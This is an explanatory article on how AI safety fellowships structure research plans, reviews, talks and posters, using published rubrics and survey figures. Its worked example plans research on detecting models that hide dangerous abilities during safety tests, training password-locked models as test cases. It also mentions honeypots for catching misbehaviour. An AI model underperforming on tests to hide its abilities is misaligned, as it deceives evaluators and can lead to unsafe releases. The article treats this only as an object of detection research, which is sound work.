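# Milestones, research plans and final deliverables in cohort-based AI safety programs

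## What fellows are asked to produce, and when

AI safety research is the study of how to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents, or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Many people who want to enter the field have backgrounds in mathematics, physics, software engineering, law or government but have never done this kind of research. Several organizations run fellowships to bring them in. Most are cohort-based programs, in which a group starts and ends together on a fixed calendar and each member carries out one research project, alone or in a small team. The program sets dates for participants to present work such as a plan, a progress report, a poster or a paper.

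MATS, one of the larger programs, runs in Berkeley and London. Its *Frequently asked questions* gives its full name as Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. In a guide for applicants to its summer round, MATS (2026) counted over 500 researchers and more than 100 mentors since late 2021. The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is remote and part-time. It offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026 and called that round the largest of any AI safety research fellowship so far.

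Most programs call their participants fellows. MATS used to call them "scholars", a word that still appears in its documents, and SPAR calls them "mentees". A mentor is an experienced researcher who supervises a fellow's project, often alongside a job at an AI company, a university, a government institute or a nonprofit. MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. ERA, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, England, promises a weekly one-hour call in its *Frequently Asked Questions*.

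An hour a week is not much supervision for a beginner working full-time on a project. Part of the gap is filled by research managers, staff members who meet fellows regularly to discuss planning, obstacles and progress. At ERA, the mentor is an outside specialist in the subject, while the research manager manages the project and comments on the research when their expertise overlaps with the mentor's. At MATS, research managers meet most fellows and mentors every week.

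The main program lasts nine weeks at Pivotal, a fellowship in London, and four months at the AI company Anthropic. A program's length is a poor guide to the amount of work, though. MATS and SPAR both describe their programs as running for about three months. A full-time MATS fellow in winter 2027 will work 12 weeks of 40 hours, or 480 hours in all. A SPAR mentee in spring 2026 had about 13 weeks of 5 to 20 hours, or about 65 to 260 hours in all.

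After the main program, many fellows are selected to continue their research in a funded extension phase. MATS offers extensions of 6 or 12 months and accepts about 80% of applicants. It also reports that about 75% of all fellows continue, and that the extension makes up roughly 60% of the time fellows spend in the program. Pivotal offers up to six months and accepted about 90% for extensions in its previous cohort. ERA's *About the Fellowship* advertises funded positions of six months or more, but only for its top fellows.

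MATS also uses the milestones to decide which fellows continue into the extension, which funds them for another 6 to 12 months. It bases the decision partly on the mentor's endorsement and partly on a double-blind review of the work fellows submitted during the 12 weeks, in which reviewers and fellows do not know each other's identity. The research plan that fellows first write to help them think therefore also serves as an application for further funding.

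### The four kinds of milestone

A milestone is a product or review due on a date the program sets. The usual milestones are a research plan, a midpoint review, a closing presentation and a written output.

A research plan is a short document that states the project, the reason for doing it, the planned work and the expected outputs. The reason usually includes a threat model, which describes how AI could cause the harm the project is meant to reduce, and a theory of change, which lists the steps by which the project's results are supposed to reduce it. Suppose a fellow wants to detect whether a model hides its abilities during safety tests. The threat model might be that a developer releases a dangerous system because the tests understated what it could do. In the theory of change, the fellow would have to explain who would use the detector, at what point before release, and what they would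 do differently after a positive result.

The plan is meant to expose a weak or oversized project while there is still time to fix it. AI Safety Camp, an online program in which volunteers form teams around proposed projects, judges each proposal on its theory of change, its downside risks, the project lead's skills and available time, and whether a remote team could do the work in three months. The organizers reject projects they expect to advance AI capabilities more than safety. Prospective team members also read the proposals when deciding where to apply.

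A midpoint review is a check about halfway through on whether to continue, narrow or change the project. A pivot is a switch to a different question or method during the program. Few programs announce a separate midpoint review. SPAR did in 2025, as a midterm report, and at MATS the research plan is due midway, so it can serve as a review too. Other programs probably review projects in their weekly meetings. Projects do change course. When AI Safety Camp invited the public to its closing talks in April 2024, it warned that some projects would differ from their original plans and that a few had been dropped.

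The remaining two milestones are final deliverables, due at the end of the program. A closing presentation is a talk or a poster, usually given at a symposium where the whole cohort presents its work. AI Safety Camp gave each team ten minutes in 2024, with breakout rooms afterwards for questions. SPAR calls its symposium Demo Day. For December 13, 2025, it scheduled an hour and a half of posters, an hour of lightning talks (very short presentations), a career fair and a prize announcement. Staff from research organizations attend, so mentees present to possible employers as well as to peers. That Demo Day came a week before SPAR's autumn round officially ended, so mentees had slightly less time to get presentable results than the round's official dates suggest.

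A written output can be a paper, a report, a policy brief, a series of blog posts or documented code. It lets people who missed the presentation check the work or build on it, and it gives the fellow something to show afterwards. SPAR (2025) said it required reports so that mentors and mentees would both have "legible outputs" from a project. LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) says a published result is evidence to an employer that the participant can do research.

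### Six calendars compared

The table lists one recent or upcoming round for each of six programs. "Not stated" means the program's own description of the round leaves the point unclear.

| Program and round | Length and hours | What is due, and when | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2027 | 12 weeks, 40 hours a week | Research plan midway; presentation at the symposium at the end | Both customary; no paper on the list |
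| LASR Labs, winter 2027 | 13 weeks, full-time | Project preferences at the end of the first week; submitted paper by the end | Paper compulsory for every team |
| ERA, winter 2027 | 10 weeks, full-time | Symposium presentation and written output; exact dates not stated | Both expected; format of the written output open |
| SPAR, spring 2026 | 3 months, 5–20 hours a week | Regular written reports; Demo Day at the end | Reports compulsory; Demo Day not stated |
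| AI Safety Camp, 2026 | 14 weeks; project leads at least 10 hours a week | Refined proposal in October 2025, before teams form; final presentation in late April 2026 | Proposal compulsory for project leads; presentation not stated |
| Pivotal, third quarter of 2026 | 9 weeks, in person | Research output, typically a paper or policy brief; interim dates not stated | Not stated |

MATS says that fellows "traditionally" submit a plan and present at the symposium. In writing about summer 2026, it said that fellows complete two milestones, that the first had in the past been a project proposal or research plan, and that the second was a poster. The poster therefore looks firmly fixed, and the form of the first milestone somewhat less so.

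Cohort length can also vary. A MATS cohort that began on September 28, 2026 runs for ten weeks, as part of a move to three cohorts a year. If the research plan is still due midway, those fellows have about five weeks to carry it out, compared with six in a 12-week cohort.

Anthropic announces no interim milestones for its fellows, who work toward a public output such as a paper. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which pairs researchers from other sciences with AI safety mentors, by contrast required structured reporting throughout its three-month fellowship in 2024. The fellowship opened with a retreat and closed with a symposium. The organizers had cut the usual closing retreat for lack of money, and later found that a clean ending was more valuable than they had expected.

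### Who chooses the question

These calendars differ most in whether a research plan exists before fellows join. At AI Safety Camp, project leads write the plan before team members apply. Leads for the 2026 round had until October 19, 2025 to refine their proposals with help from the organizers, who judged only the refined version. Team members could apply from October 25, choosing among questions the leads had already worked out, and work began on January 12, twelve weeks after the proposals were due.

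At SPAR, too, mentors submit projects and mentees apply to them, but the team still has to plan the work. SPAR's *Program Overview* asked groups to settle the project plan, objectives, regular meetings and a system for tracking tasks at the outset. Pivotal (2025) moved toward this model by having applicants choose a mentor first, so that projects would be well scoped from the start. It advised applicants who preferred to be matched with a mentor to also consider ERA. At Anthropic, mentors pitch ideas, and fellows pick one and shape it with the mentor.

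LASR Labs participants spend the first week, called week 0, studying and criticizing a handful of possible projects, and then state their preferences. The program sorts them into teams of three or four. LASR Labs argues that choosing a question is itself a research decision, and often the most important one. It also concedes that learning to judge which projects are promising often takes many years, so a week can give participants practice in choosing but is unlikely to make them good at it.

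ERA and MATS are at the other end. ERA makes its offers first, then develops project ideas with its fellows and finds them mentors. MATS fellows apply to work with particular mentors, but they typically settle on a project with their mentor in the early weeks and keep revising the plan. A plan written in the middle of the program should be more realistic than one written on the first day, because by then the fellow has some evidence about what works, but up to half the time has gone. An early plan saves those weeks but gives the fellow less practice in finding a question, which is a large part of what an independent researcher does.

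### Whether a paper is compulsory

Of the six programs in the table, only LASR Labs requires every team to write a paper. Each team must submit its paper as a preprint (a paper posted publicly before peer review), a workshop paper or a conference paper. The program can require only submission, since reviewers decide on acceptance.

ERA expects every fellow to produce a written output, but the form depends on the project. It can be a policy brief, a technical report, an audit of someone else's result, or a strategy document for a new organization. Pivotal fellows typically produce a paper or policy brief, though other formats are also common. MATS does not list a paper among its milestones, but many fellows write one.

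SPAR has required reports but not papers, although it says most of its projects lead to papers or preprints. For spring 2025, it made a midterm and a final report mandatory and left the poster session optional. For the September to December 2025 round, it listed the poster session as a third key deliverable and described the reports as something like informal research papers, written jointly by the team. By spring 2026, its description for mentors mentioned only regular written reports.

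Whatever the format, the research question has to be manageable in the time available. SPAR looks for projects that a team can scope to three months of part-time work. AI Safety Camp suggests that a lead with a very ambitious project choose a smaller sub-goal, and ERA offers to help fellows find something ambitious but achievable.

This is harder for open-ended inquiry, meaning research whose question, method or likely result nobody can fix in advance. Programs differ on how much of it they want. LASR Labs distinguishes itself from programs structured around open-ended exploration, while MATS tells people who want tightly scoped tasks with well-defined answers that they may be happier elsewhere.

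Supporters of fixed milestones argue that deadlines and required outputs get inexperienced researchers to finish, and give them work that mentors, funders and employers can judge. Critics argue that the same deadlines push fellows toward questions they can answer quickly and present well, and away from slower or less certain work that may matter more for safety.

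## How research plans and midpoint reviews shape a project

MATS has published the research plan assignment it gave its fellows in summer 2024 and the rubric its graders used. According to MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), fellows had to submit about two to five pages by Friday, July 19. MATS estimated this would take five to eight hours, though it expected some fellows to keep working on the plan for much longer.

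### What went into the plan

Fellows first described the project in at most 120 characters, then in an abstract of at most 1,000 characters. They then gave a threat model, or a risk factor that the project would address, and a theory of change. The theory of change had to cover the main ways the project could fail and why the fellow had picked this project in particular. Fellows then listed the research they would do during the program and what they expected to produce, such as a blog post or a symposium talk. Finally, they briefly described what they would do after the program if the plan worked.

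MATS let fellows write their research plans in bullet points, leave questions open and submit one plan for a whole team. Fellows who thought their plan contained an infohazard (information that could do harm if it spread) could ask for another format. MATS wanted clear and concise writing and recommended "reasoning transparency", which means showing what a conclusion rests on and how sure the writer is of it.

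MATS modeled the research plan on what it considered an ideal application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives grants for AI safety research. The plan mostly covers work during the program and the application mostly covers work after it, but both need a threat model and a theory of change. MATS wanted all fellows to practice explaining their research to funders, even those who did not intend to apply.

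Graders scored each plan out of 100, with 20 points for the threat model. To earn them, a fellow had to explain how much the work could reduce the risk, how feasible that was, and how little work others were already doing on the approach.

The theory of change was worth 40 points. Graders looked for a reasonable account of how the research would affect the risk, with the key assumptions stated. They also wanted to know how the research could fail, whether anyone could misuse it, and what the fellow would do about either problem. Reasoning transparency counted here too.

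Planned activities and outputs made up the remaining 40. Graders looked for specific products and specific activities, such as training runs, mathematical proofs or interviews. They checked whether the fellow had enough time, mentoring and money for computing, and whether the results could be used to judge if the project had succeeded. A plan also needed a timeline, including some idea of how it would change if the research did not work.

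The research plan rubric assigned 60 of its 100 points to the reasons for the project and 40 to the work. It had no points for early results, although fellows had been doing research for weeks by the time they wrote the plan. Several criteria also rewarded a good explanation more than a good project. A fellow could earn those points by arguing clearly that a problem was important and neglected, even if their experiment was mediocre.

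### Turning a vague idea into a plan

The fellow in the earlier example wants to detect whether AI models hide their abilities during safety tests. A first draft of the plan might read: "Language models may learn to hide what they can do. This would be dangerous, because we rely on tests to tell us which models are safe. We will run experiments on open models to find ways of detecting it, and publish the results." Nothing in this is wrong, but a mentor who read it would not know what the fellow was going to do first.

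A better version describes a particular harm: a model that can help someone make a weapon does badly on the test for that ability, so the developer releases it. The plan also names a user, a team that tests models before release. If the detector gives a positive result, the team fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a small set of examples), repeats the test, and uses the higher score.

The experiment has to fit into the remaining five weeks. The fellow will train three small open models to answer chemistry questions wrongly unless the prompt contains a password. The fellow can measure each model's hidden ability by testing it with the password. The fellow will then fine-tune each model on 10, 100 and 1,000 correct answers to other chemistry questions, and measure how much of the ability comes back without the password.

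However, fine-tuning might teach a model chemistry it never knew, which would look the same as recovering a hidden ability. The fellow therefore adds a control, a model that is bad at chemistry because it never learned much of it. The method counts as a success if it restores at least 80% of the lost score in two of the three models while the control barely improves.

The fellow trains the models in week six and checks at the end of week seven whether they hide the ability. If only one does, the fellow continues with that one, and if none does, the fellow writes up why the training failed. Weeks eight and nine are for the main experiment, and week ten is for the talk. The fellow also acknowledges a large uncertainty, which is that a model trained to hide an ability may behave differently from one that learned to do so by itself.

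MATS did not divide up the points within the three parts of its rubric, so the scores below are only illustrative.

| Part of the rubric | Vague version | Better version | Where the better version still loses points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model (20) | 7 | 16 | Little on who else is working on the problem |
| Theory of change (40) | 10 | 32 | No answer to the uncertainty about trained models; little on misuse of the results |
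| Planned activities and outputs (40) | 8 | 34 | Hardly any time for failed runs |
| Total (100) | 25 | 82 | |

The rewrite gains 57 points before the fellow has run anything. Part of the gain is presentation, but the control and the fallbacks change the project itself, and the fellow might not have thought of them without having to write down what would count as success. If the fellow had left out the control, a grader who did not know this kind of research well would probably have given nearly the same score, though a mentor in the field would be more likely to notice the omission.

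### A plan due in week five

July 19 fell in the fifth week of a ten-week program, so the fellows wrote these plans for projects already under way. They had some early results to plan with, but after a month of work it was harder to admit that a project was a bad idea than it would have been in the first week.

Feedback from the graders could do little to change the main project. MATS told fellows to expect it by the end of the summer program, and comments that arrive in week ten are too late to affect experiments run in weeks six to nine. Any earlier improvement had to come from writing the plan or from people who read drafts. MATS recommended that fellows consult their mentors and the research management team, and share drafts with their peers. For the previous cohort, MATS had also held a workshop and office hours on the plan.

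The plan was not binding. MATS said the work could depart from it somewhat, so it was a much weaker commitment than a registered report, where a journal approves a study's method before the results exist. Fellows whose projects changed significantly during the extension might have to contact the fund paying for them, but that was a condition of the grant, not of the plan.

MATS has not always placed the deadline midway. One of its program descriptions has MATS fellows writing the plan about a month in.

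Project leads at AI Safety Camp write their plans before they have a team, so the camp tells them to write for a potential applicant. They begin with a summary of 50 to 200 words, then state how many people the project needs, usually three to five including the lead, and how many hours a week they will work on it themselves.

The camp's template covers scope more thoroughly than the MATS rubric. It prompts leads for the first step, a backup plan, what is out of scope, and the most and least ambitious versions of the project. The least ambitious version is probably the most useful of these for a remote team whose members barely know each other, because they know from the start what they can fall back on and don't have to negotiate it in week ten.

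AI Safety Camp also separates two kinds of risk that MATS put together under risk analysis. The possibility that a step proves harder than expected belongs in the project plan. The section on downside risks covers only ways the project could make the world worse, such as by spreading dangerous information or speeding up AI capabilities, so the chance of achieving nothing doesn't count.

The weakness of such an early plan is that the lead has to guess how the work will go. Pivotal's mentor-first approach leaves more of the guessing to experienced people. Pivotal (2025) said its mentors had thought carefully about which research contributions would be most valuable. This makes sense for a nine-week program, since a plan written in week five would leave only four weeks to carry it out. But experienced mentors can also misjudge how long an experiment will take, so somebody still has to check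 on the project partway through.

ERA's experience suggests that an early plan can be useful even when the fellow later abandons it. Before its 2023 fellowship began, research managers spent one to three hours meeting with each fellow to work out the theory of change, plus an hour or two reading documents. ERA found this helpful when projects changed direction, because having the original reasoning written down made it easier to see which assumption had been wrong and where to start again. This is the staff's impression, and ERA did not compare these fellows with others who had no plan.

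### Middling grades and neglected plans

In summer 2023, one MATS staff member and seven alumni graded the plans, and the average score was 74 out of 100. Fellows lost the most points on the threat model and theory of change, and did better on describing the research itself. In winter 2023–24, ten alumni graded the plans, and MATS reported a median of 76, with medians of 15 out of 20 for the threat model and 32 out of 40 for each of the other two parts. MATS concluded that most fellows could formulate and present a research plan effectively.

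The change from 74 to 76 means very little. The first figure is an average and the second a median, the graders were different, and neither figure measures how closely two graders would agree about the same plan. MATS also graded each plan only once. To find out whether fellows learned anything from the exercise, MATS would have to grade both a first draft and a final version, or compare the grades with how the projects turned out.

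Another reason to be careful with the grades is that some fellows neglected the plan, as MATS reported after the summer of 2023. Some did not intend to apply for the extension, while others already had funding and did not expect the plan to matter much to the decision. Some mentors had also encouraged their fellows to prioritize their research over the plan. A low grade could therefore reflect a badly thought-out project or a fellow who put other work first.

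MATS did not say how many fellows or mentors this involved. Those who skipped the work because they had no use for a good grade were treating the plan as an application form. If they had found it useful for thinking about their projects, they would have had a reason to do it properly even without the extension.

The mentors' advice is harder to interpret. MATS later estimated that a plan takes five to eight hours, at most 2.5% of the eight-week summer program at 40 hours a week. Unless fellows were spending far longer than that, time alone seems a poor reason to skip it. The mentors may have thought they had already discussed the same material in meetings, and for some fellows they were probably right. By 2024, MATS was telling fellows that the plan "should not get in the way of conducting research".

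### What has rested on the plan

In 2023, MATS accepted 25 of the 33 summer fellows who applied for the extension. It looked mainly at mentor endorsements, plan grades, and whether the fellow had found independent funding. It used the same criteria after the winter 2023–24 program, when it accepted 36 of 50 applicants.

It is hard to tell how much the grade mattered. In its review of the winter program, MATS listed the grades among its criteria but wrote that they informed these decisions only "occasionally". In its later review of the extension, MATS again listed high-quality research plans, evaluated by alumni and contractors, as a criterion.

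The plan also had an indirect effect through funding, because many winter fellows reused parts of it in their applications to the Long-Term Future Fund. Of the 42 who applied to the fund for the extension, 30 received money, which then counted in their favor at MATS. A weak plan could therefore hurt a fellow's chances with the graders and, if its weaknesses carried over into the grant application, with the fund as well.

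A research plan could also affect a fellow's extension through the mentor. In the summer 2024 assignment, MATS told fellows that the mentor's assessment remained the main basis for the extension, and that they should assume mentors would read the plan and take it into account.

By January 2026, the criteria MATS described no longer included outside funding, only the mentor's endorsement and the double-blind review of milestones. This probably gave the written plan more weight, because blind reviewers cannot make allowances for a fellow they like or for one whose first mentor was never available.

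For the cohort that began in September 2026, MATS describes the criteria slightly differently, as mentor evaluation and its own review of "proposed research". That could mean the plan from the middle of the program or a new proposal for the extension. MATS now arranges the funding itself, at $7,680 a month for stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for computing. Six months of stipend and housing comes to $46,080, and whether a fellow receives it may depend partly on the mid-program plan, which some fellows in 2023 put little effort into.

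Still, most fellows who apply for an extension get one, so a plan can be decisive for only a minority. It is also unclear how often reviewers overrule a mentor who wants to keep a fellow.

### What happens at the midpoint

A midpoint review is most useful when the fellow has decided beforehand what to look for. In the example of the hidden chemistry knowledge, the review fits naturally at the end of week seven, when the fellow learns how many of the three models hide their ability and can turn to the plan's fallbacks. Without those fallbacks, a fellow could easily spend weeks eight and nine trying to fix the models and have no result to present.

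ERA held midpoint presentations in 2023. In an example agenda for the fellowship's second week, the research manager goes through the key points the fellow should address and emphasizes that content matters more than polished slides. The manager also asks how the fellow's goals have shifted since the start.

Halfway through the winter 2023–24 MATS program, the mentors' review focused on the fellows, rating each from 1 to 10 on technical skill, knowledge of the field, theory of change and "research taste". Research taste includes noticing that a direction is unproductive and changing it, which is what a midpoint review requires. On this scale, a 3 meant that the fellow was not often confident about when to stop and pivot. A 5 meant that the fellow noticed when they were stuck but did not necessarily find a better direction, and an 8 meant that they typically found and pursued good directions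 independently.

Mentors rated fellows' research taste 7.2 on average. Taken at face value, this suggests that the typical fellow could manage a change of direction with a little help. But mentors tended to rate fellows more highly than the fellows rated themselves, and an average doesn't show which fellows were struggling and most needed a review.

### Weekly research management

A midpoint review leaves several weeks in which a project can go wrong unnoticed. In summer 2023, MATS offered fellows optional coaching sessions. Of the 60 fellows, 49 went at least once, but ten of them used half of the hours. The coaches did not usually talk to mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches, so nobody was well placed to notice a problem the two shared.

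That autumn, MATS also tried having a staff member hold a compulsory weekly check-in with each fellow mentored by Ethan Perez. The staff member asked how the project was going, what the main bottlenecks were, how much computing power the fellow was using and needed, and whether the fellow had any feedback for Perez. The staff member summarized the answers in a weekly report to Perez, who said the notes gave him almost all the value of his own check-ins. MATS made this its main form of support in the winter, and 92% of the 56 fellows who answered its final survey had met a research manager at least once.

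ERA's research managers held similar meetings, spending an hour a week with each fellow and half an hour preparing. They went over current bottlenecks and last week's tasks, then agreed on goals for the coming week with the fellow. This caught some optimistic planning. As an example of an unpleasant surprise, ERA describes a fellow who planned to use an existing implementation in a software library, but there wasn't one. Such a problem might set a fellow back a few days if it came up in a weekly meeting, but could end the project if it came up only at the midpoint.

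Frequent meetings did not ensure that fellows and managers agreed on how ambitious a project should be. Some ERA fellows wished their managers had reminded them more often of their original, ambitious goals, and one had different ambitions for the project than the manager. When a manager focuses on next week's tasks, a fellow can stay busy even as the project gradually becomes less interesting.

Managers' ability to judge the research is also limited. Some ERA fellows thought their managers were too junior, though others benefited a lot from managers who happened to know their field. At MATS, 40% of mentors with a research manager suggested the manager could use more research experience.

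For the winter 2023–24 program, MATS asked fellows how much more they had accomplished because of research management. The median answer was 10% and the average 14%. Mentors' answers about their own work had a median of 10% and an average of 12%. Fellows also estimated how many extra productive hours they had gained over the ten weeks, with a median of 10 and an average of 21.

The two medians are somewhat inconsistent. MATS considered the questions functionally similar, but ten hours is 2.5% of ten 40-hour weeks, while accomplishing 10% more at the same pace would take about 40 extra hours. Managers may have mostly helped fellows spend their time on better things, which would raise the 10% figure but not the ten-hour one. Or people may be bad at estimating this. The question also did not specify whether to subtract the time spent in the meetings.

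These are guesses about what would have happened without a research manager, from people who had one. The program's own staff asked the questions, and a fellow who liked the manager may well have given a generous answer. Nonresponse is less of a concern, because most of the cohort replied. MATS could have compared these fellows with those whose mentors had no research manager, but those mentors may differ in other ways. Assigning managers at random would give a much better estimate.

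Other answers from the same survey suggest a modest benefit. The median fellow called research management a small portion of the program's value. The median fellow valued the meetings as much as a $1,000 grant, and the median mentor as much as a $3,000 grant. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would have stepped in and done the job better. One experienced researcher working alone found little use for the meetings apart from ideas for the research plan.

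Research managers seem to matter more later on, when fellows no longer have fixed dates to meet. MATS found that research managers helped fellows more during the extension from April to July 2024 than in the main program, largely because mentors had become less involved. MATS also thought many of these fellows would benefit from setting milestones and planning around conference deadlines, since they tended to focus on hands-on tasks.

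### Who can stop or redirect a project

Research managers can suggest that a fellow change course and can warn the mentor, but the fellow or the mentor usually decides. How they share that decision varies a great deal. In summer 2023, about a quarter of MATS fellows reported total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter had received a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were somewhere in between.

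Mentors differ just as much in the current cohort, which MATS describes in *Autumn 2026* (2026). Each project in the Anthropic group has a primary mentor who is the main decision-maker on its key milestones. One biosecurity mentor gives fellows wide latitude to choose a project but has to agree that it is useful and viable. A group of defensive cybersecurity mentors assigns the direction and leaves the tactics to the fellow. MATS's *Strategy and Forecasting* describes a group of mentors that requires fellows to get sign-off before pursuing a project and may make them change its scope if they stray from the target area.

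The mentors from Anthropic also let fellows drop ideas early. Fellows have about a week to try out projects before they state their preferences, and they start on an assigned project in the second week. A fellow who drops an idea during the trial week loses a few days of work and doesn't have to explain the decision in a report.

A mentor can redirect a project only if they know how it is going. One fellow in the winter 2023–24 program met a remote mentor for 20 to 30 minutes a week in the last two or three weeks, and spent most of that time giving updates. Another fellow realized too late that one mentor wanted to focus on coding and did not want to discuss the high-level direction. In cases like these, a change of direction depends almost entirely on the fellow, who may be the person least able to judge when the project needs one.

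### Why fellows hide trouble from their mentors

The mentor who could help most with a failing project often also decides whether the fellow continues. MATS has acknowledged that this can discourage fellows from revealing problems, because mentors evaluate them for the extension and may also give their opinion to outside funders. For example, if a fellow discovers in week six that the main experiment has a serious flaw, the mentor might be able to suggest a fix in ten minutes. But the fellow also has to consider how the news will look in an endorsement a few weeks later, and may prefer to spend those weeks trying to solve the problem alone.

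MATS first dealt with this by having its coaches in summer 2023 keep what fellows told them from anyone who evaluated the fellows, including mentors. By the end of that program, the coaching team had begun to think the policy was too strict, because mentors were missing information they could have used to help. Research managers now report to mentors with the fellow's consent. The staff member who worked with Perez's fellows used to let them edit the reports before they went out.

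The reports have revealed some problems. One mentor said the research manager noticed small problems and dissatisfaction, which the mentor could then address in the next meeting. The mentor would probably have missed them or found out much later. Another mentor valued having a check on things a fellow might not say directly. Neither mentor could know what the fellows had kept from their research managers.

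Consent also has a limit, because a fellow who fears a bad evaluation can leave the worst news out of the report or never mention it to the research manager. MATS fellows could instead take conflicts and personal difficulties to a community manager, a role the program tried to keep separate from evaluation. One fellow asked the community manager whether to be more positive or more realistic when discussing other fellows' projects.

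## What closing talks, posters and papers reward

Most people who hear a fellow's closing talk have not read the weekly reports or seen the failed experiments, so they judge the project by what the fellow can tell them in a few minutes. For its summer 2023 program, MATS published the instructions and grading rubric for this talk.

### The symposium talk of summer 2023

According to MATS's *Scholar Symposium Talk* (2023), each fellow had a strict ten-minute slot on Friday, September 1. MATS suggested talking for about five minutes and leaving five for questions. Abstracts and slides were due on Wednesday evening, but fellows could still change their slides afterward. Everyone had to present by default, though a research group could give one talk together.

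For the talk, MATS fellows had to describe their project, their reasons for doing it, their findings, and any future work worth pursuing. MATS estimated that this would take three to four hours to prepare, and it let fellows present incomplete results and raise questions they couldn't answer. A fellow could therefore keep running experiments almost until the end.

Unlike the research plan, the talk did not count toward the extension. But MATS warned that staff from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, might attend, and that a talk could help or hurt a fellow's application for funding. Potential employers might also attend, and MATS advised fellows to dress accordingly. MATS allowed fellows to present partial results, but a fellow might still have hesitated to do so in front of someone who would soon read their grant application.

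### Fourteen criteria, line by line

The audience, including other fellows, graded the talks. Each fellow presenting in person had to watch and evaluate at least two. Graders marked each talk from 1 (poor) to 5 (amazing) on each of three parts: What, Why and Style. The table lists what a talk needed for the top mark in each part and whether graders were scoring the strength of the evidence or the difficulty of the question.

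| Part and points | Needed for the top mark | Strength of evidence? | Difficulty of question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What (50) | Thorough explanation of the project | No | No |
| What | Clear and concise findings, tied to the project's goals | No | No |
| What | Significance of the findings | No | No |
| What | Clear future directions | No | Only as a fault |
| What | Mastery of the content | Indirectly | No |
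| Why (30) | Plausible threat model | No | No |
| Why | Comprehensive theory of change | No | No |
| Why | Failure modes and hazards addressed with care | Indirectly | No |
| Why | Reasoning transparency | Indirectly | No |
| Style (20) | Useful, well-organized visual aids | No | No |
| Style | Engagement with the audience and compelling answers | Indirectly | No |
| Style | Engaging, confident delivery | No | No |
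| Style | Clear structure, with time left for questions | No | No |
| Style | Excellent communication skills | No | No |

None of these criteria directly measures the strength of the evidence. Reasoning transparency comes closest, and graders could mark a talk down for illogical or flawed reasoning. But a fellow who says that a result rests on one run of one model is as transparent as one who ran the experiment twenty times. Graders also had to reward confident delivery, which is awkward for a fellow trying to explain why a result is uncertain.

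Difficulty affected the score only under future directions, where a fellow could lose points for proposing work that was "not tractable". This is fair, since a proposal nobody can carry out is not much use. But a fellow who spent the summer on a very hard question got no extra points for it.

Suppose there are two versions of the fellow who studies hidden chemistry knowledge, and only the first ran the control model, which shows whether fine-tuning recovered old knowledge or taught new chemistry. Both explain themselves well enough for a 4 on What and a 4 on Why. The first is nervous and has cluttered slides, so gets a 3 for Style, while the second gets a 5. If each mark is worth a fifth of the points available for its criterion, the fellow with the control scores 40 + 24 + 12 = 76 and the fellow without it scores 40 + 24 + 20 = 84. As with the research plan, only a specialist is likely to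 notice the missing control.

One defense of the rubric is that five minutes is too short to present the evidence properly, and graders can't score evidence they haven't seen. MATS also wanted the talks to teach fellows to communicate, so it makes sense to grade communication. The scores are less suitable as an internal measure of the program's impact, which was MATS's other use for them.

### What an average of 86 can tell us

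For the winter 2023–24 symposium, MATS stopped running talks in two rooms at once and spread them over two days so that nobody had to choose between them. Fellows gave ten-minute talks, which MATS helped them practice. The average score was 86 out of 100. Talks received an average of 15 evaluations each, with a minimum of four.

If graders used the same five marks as in 2023, and each step up the scale added a fifth of the points, a talk rated "good" on all three parts would score 80. The average talk was therefore somewhat better than good, and a perfect talk would have scored only 14 points higher, which makes it hard to pick out the best work.

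Averaging 15 evaluations reduces the effect of one unusually harsh or generous grader. If grades for the same talk have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average of 15 grades has a standard error of about 2.6 points (10/√15), compared with 5 points for the average of four. Two talks with 15 evaluations each would have to differ by about seven points before chance became an unlikely explanation. But if all the graders favor fluent speakers, adding more graders won't remove that bias.

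The graders were also probably lenient, since they included other fellows, MATS staff and alumni, many of whom knew the speaker. The contracted alumni who graded the same cohort's research plans gave a median of 76, ten points lower. The graders and criteria differed, so this gap doesn't show that the fellows were better at talks than at plans.

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, reported 76,139 reviews for the 13,763 submissions on which it reached a decision, or about 5.5 reviews each (ICLR, 2026). A MATS talk had almost three times as many evaluations. However, an ICLR reviewer can read the methods, go back to a suspicious number and ask for another experiment. Anyone in the audience could grade a MATS talk, whereas ICLR counts authors as qualified to review only if they have had a paper accepted at a major machine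 learning conference or an equivalent journal.

MATS could test how much its symposium talk scores depend on speaking ability by asking specialists who haven't heard the talks to grade written accounts of the same projects. If the two sets of scores barely agreed, the talk scores would mostly measure presentation.

### From talks to posters

By summer 2025, MATS had 98 fellows. Ten-minute talks from all of them would have taken more than 16 hours, which is probably why most no longer gave one. MATS (2025) invited ten teams to give spotlight talks at the symposium on August 22 and had every fellow contribute to a poster session. MATS says the talks were "based on" the research plans from the middle of the program, which seems to mean that it used the plans to choose the speakers.

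The next symposium, on March 28, 2026, followed the same pattern. MATS had supported 87 fellows that winter. MATS (2026) lists eight spotlight talks and 54 posters, with interpretability the largest poster group at 17 and security the smallest at four. The speakers for one talk could not present, but MATS linked to their poster.

Choosing speakers by their plans helps fellows with difficult projects, because they can earn a talk before they know whether the experiment will succeed. But a fellow who writes a mediocre plan and then finds something important may get only a poster.

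A poster gives skeptical visitors a better chance than a talk to examine the evidence. They can ask how many times the fellow ran the experiment, look at the graph again and keep asking questions, while the audience at a 2023 talk had to share five minutes. Posters can also go to reviewers who never meet the fellow, which suits the double-blind review MATS now uses for extensions. A good speaker cannot charm those reviewers, although a well-designed poster may have some of the same effect.

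MATS's publicity for the 2026 posters shows which results are easiest to advertise. It called Autohoney, a system that generates honeypots (situations meant to tempt a model to misbehave), a "standout result" and said it was 100 times faster than manual methods. It also mentioned that an AI agent had reached the world's top 40 in cybersecurity competitions. Its summary of the theoretical work on agency has nothing comparable, although that work includes formal lower bounds on what a system must know about the world to guarantee safety. Although this publicity isn't grading, it lets fellows see which kinds of results get attention.

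### Prizes and recruiters at Demo Day

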